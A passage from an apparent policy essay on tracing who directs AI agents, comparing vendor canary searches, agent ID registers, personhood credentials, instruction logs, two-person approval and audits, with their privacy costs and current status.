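Chocron and colleagues would have vendors accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they process and keep a record for auditors. Vendors would run the searches themselves, so the police wouldn't see unrelated conversations. These are good rules, but a request would still be properly authorised where the law itself bans the newspaper. Vendors would also need to keep each request secret from the operator to avoid warning a criminal, so an innocent person may never learn that somebody reviewed her session. At 200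 false matches per search, a thousand searches a year could put 200,000 innocent sessions on a reviewer's list.

Registers of agents create a similar risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a data breach could expose IDs to the public and a legal investigation could expose them to a government. It is hard to stop anyone who learns a user's identity from passing it on. A whistleblower who uses an agent to publish documents would have to trust the register's security, every official with access to it, and future governments. Personhood credentials protect names better, but they give power to the issuer. Someone could lose access to public discussion because they lack accepted documents, they refuse an iris scan, or a hostile government revokes their credential.

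Storing every operator's instructions gives the most power to whoever holds the logs. The logs would contain customers' business plans, legal worries and private quarrels, and some of those customers will be the vendor's competitors, its regulators or candidates for office. One person with free access to all this could probably get their way undetected without running any agents. The logs therefore need the same protection as the model. The vendor should record who reads them and store account holders' names separately, so that linking the two requires a second organisation and a court order. This would slow down investigations, sometimes by days that a victim can't spare, but the delay seems worthwhile unless an attack is still under way.

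It also seems best to demand identification only where an agent can seriously harm others. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified for agents that move money or contact real people. Someone who uses an agent to read, translate or draft should be able to stay anonymous, and someone who posts opinions on a forum should at most have to prove that they are one person.

### Which measure answers which question

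The table shows what each measure can establish when it works as intended. The status column describes late 2026.

| Measure | Who runs the agent? | Does one person run many? | Was the act directed? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search | Finds the account, if a vendor hosts the model | Sometimes, if several agents lead to one account | No, but it finds the session where the instructions may be | Tested by researchers on their own systems |
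| Agent ID tied to a verified identity | Yes, for operators who register honestly | Yes, if all their agents carry IDs | No | Proposed; NIST is still developing guidance |
| Personhood credential | No, by design | Limits each person's accounts on one service | No | Proposed, with some early schemes |
| Tamper-resistant log of instructions | Yes, within the organisation | Yes, within the organisation | Often, though not if the instruction was vague or given elsewhere | Mostly proposed |
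| Approval by two people | Identifies who asked and who agreed | No | Yes, for the step they approved, if they read it | Announced by Anthropic in 2025 for access to model weights |
| Outside audit | Only if records survive | Only if records survive | Sometimes, from prompts and transcripts | Happened once at OpenAI; planned at Anthropic |
| Shared access to the strongest AI | No | No | No, but it gives others the means to check and resist | Proposed |
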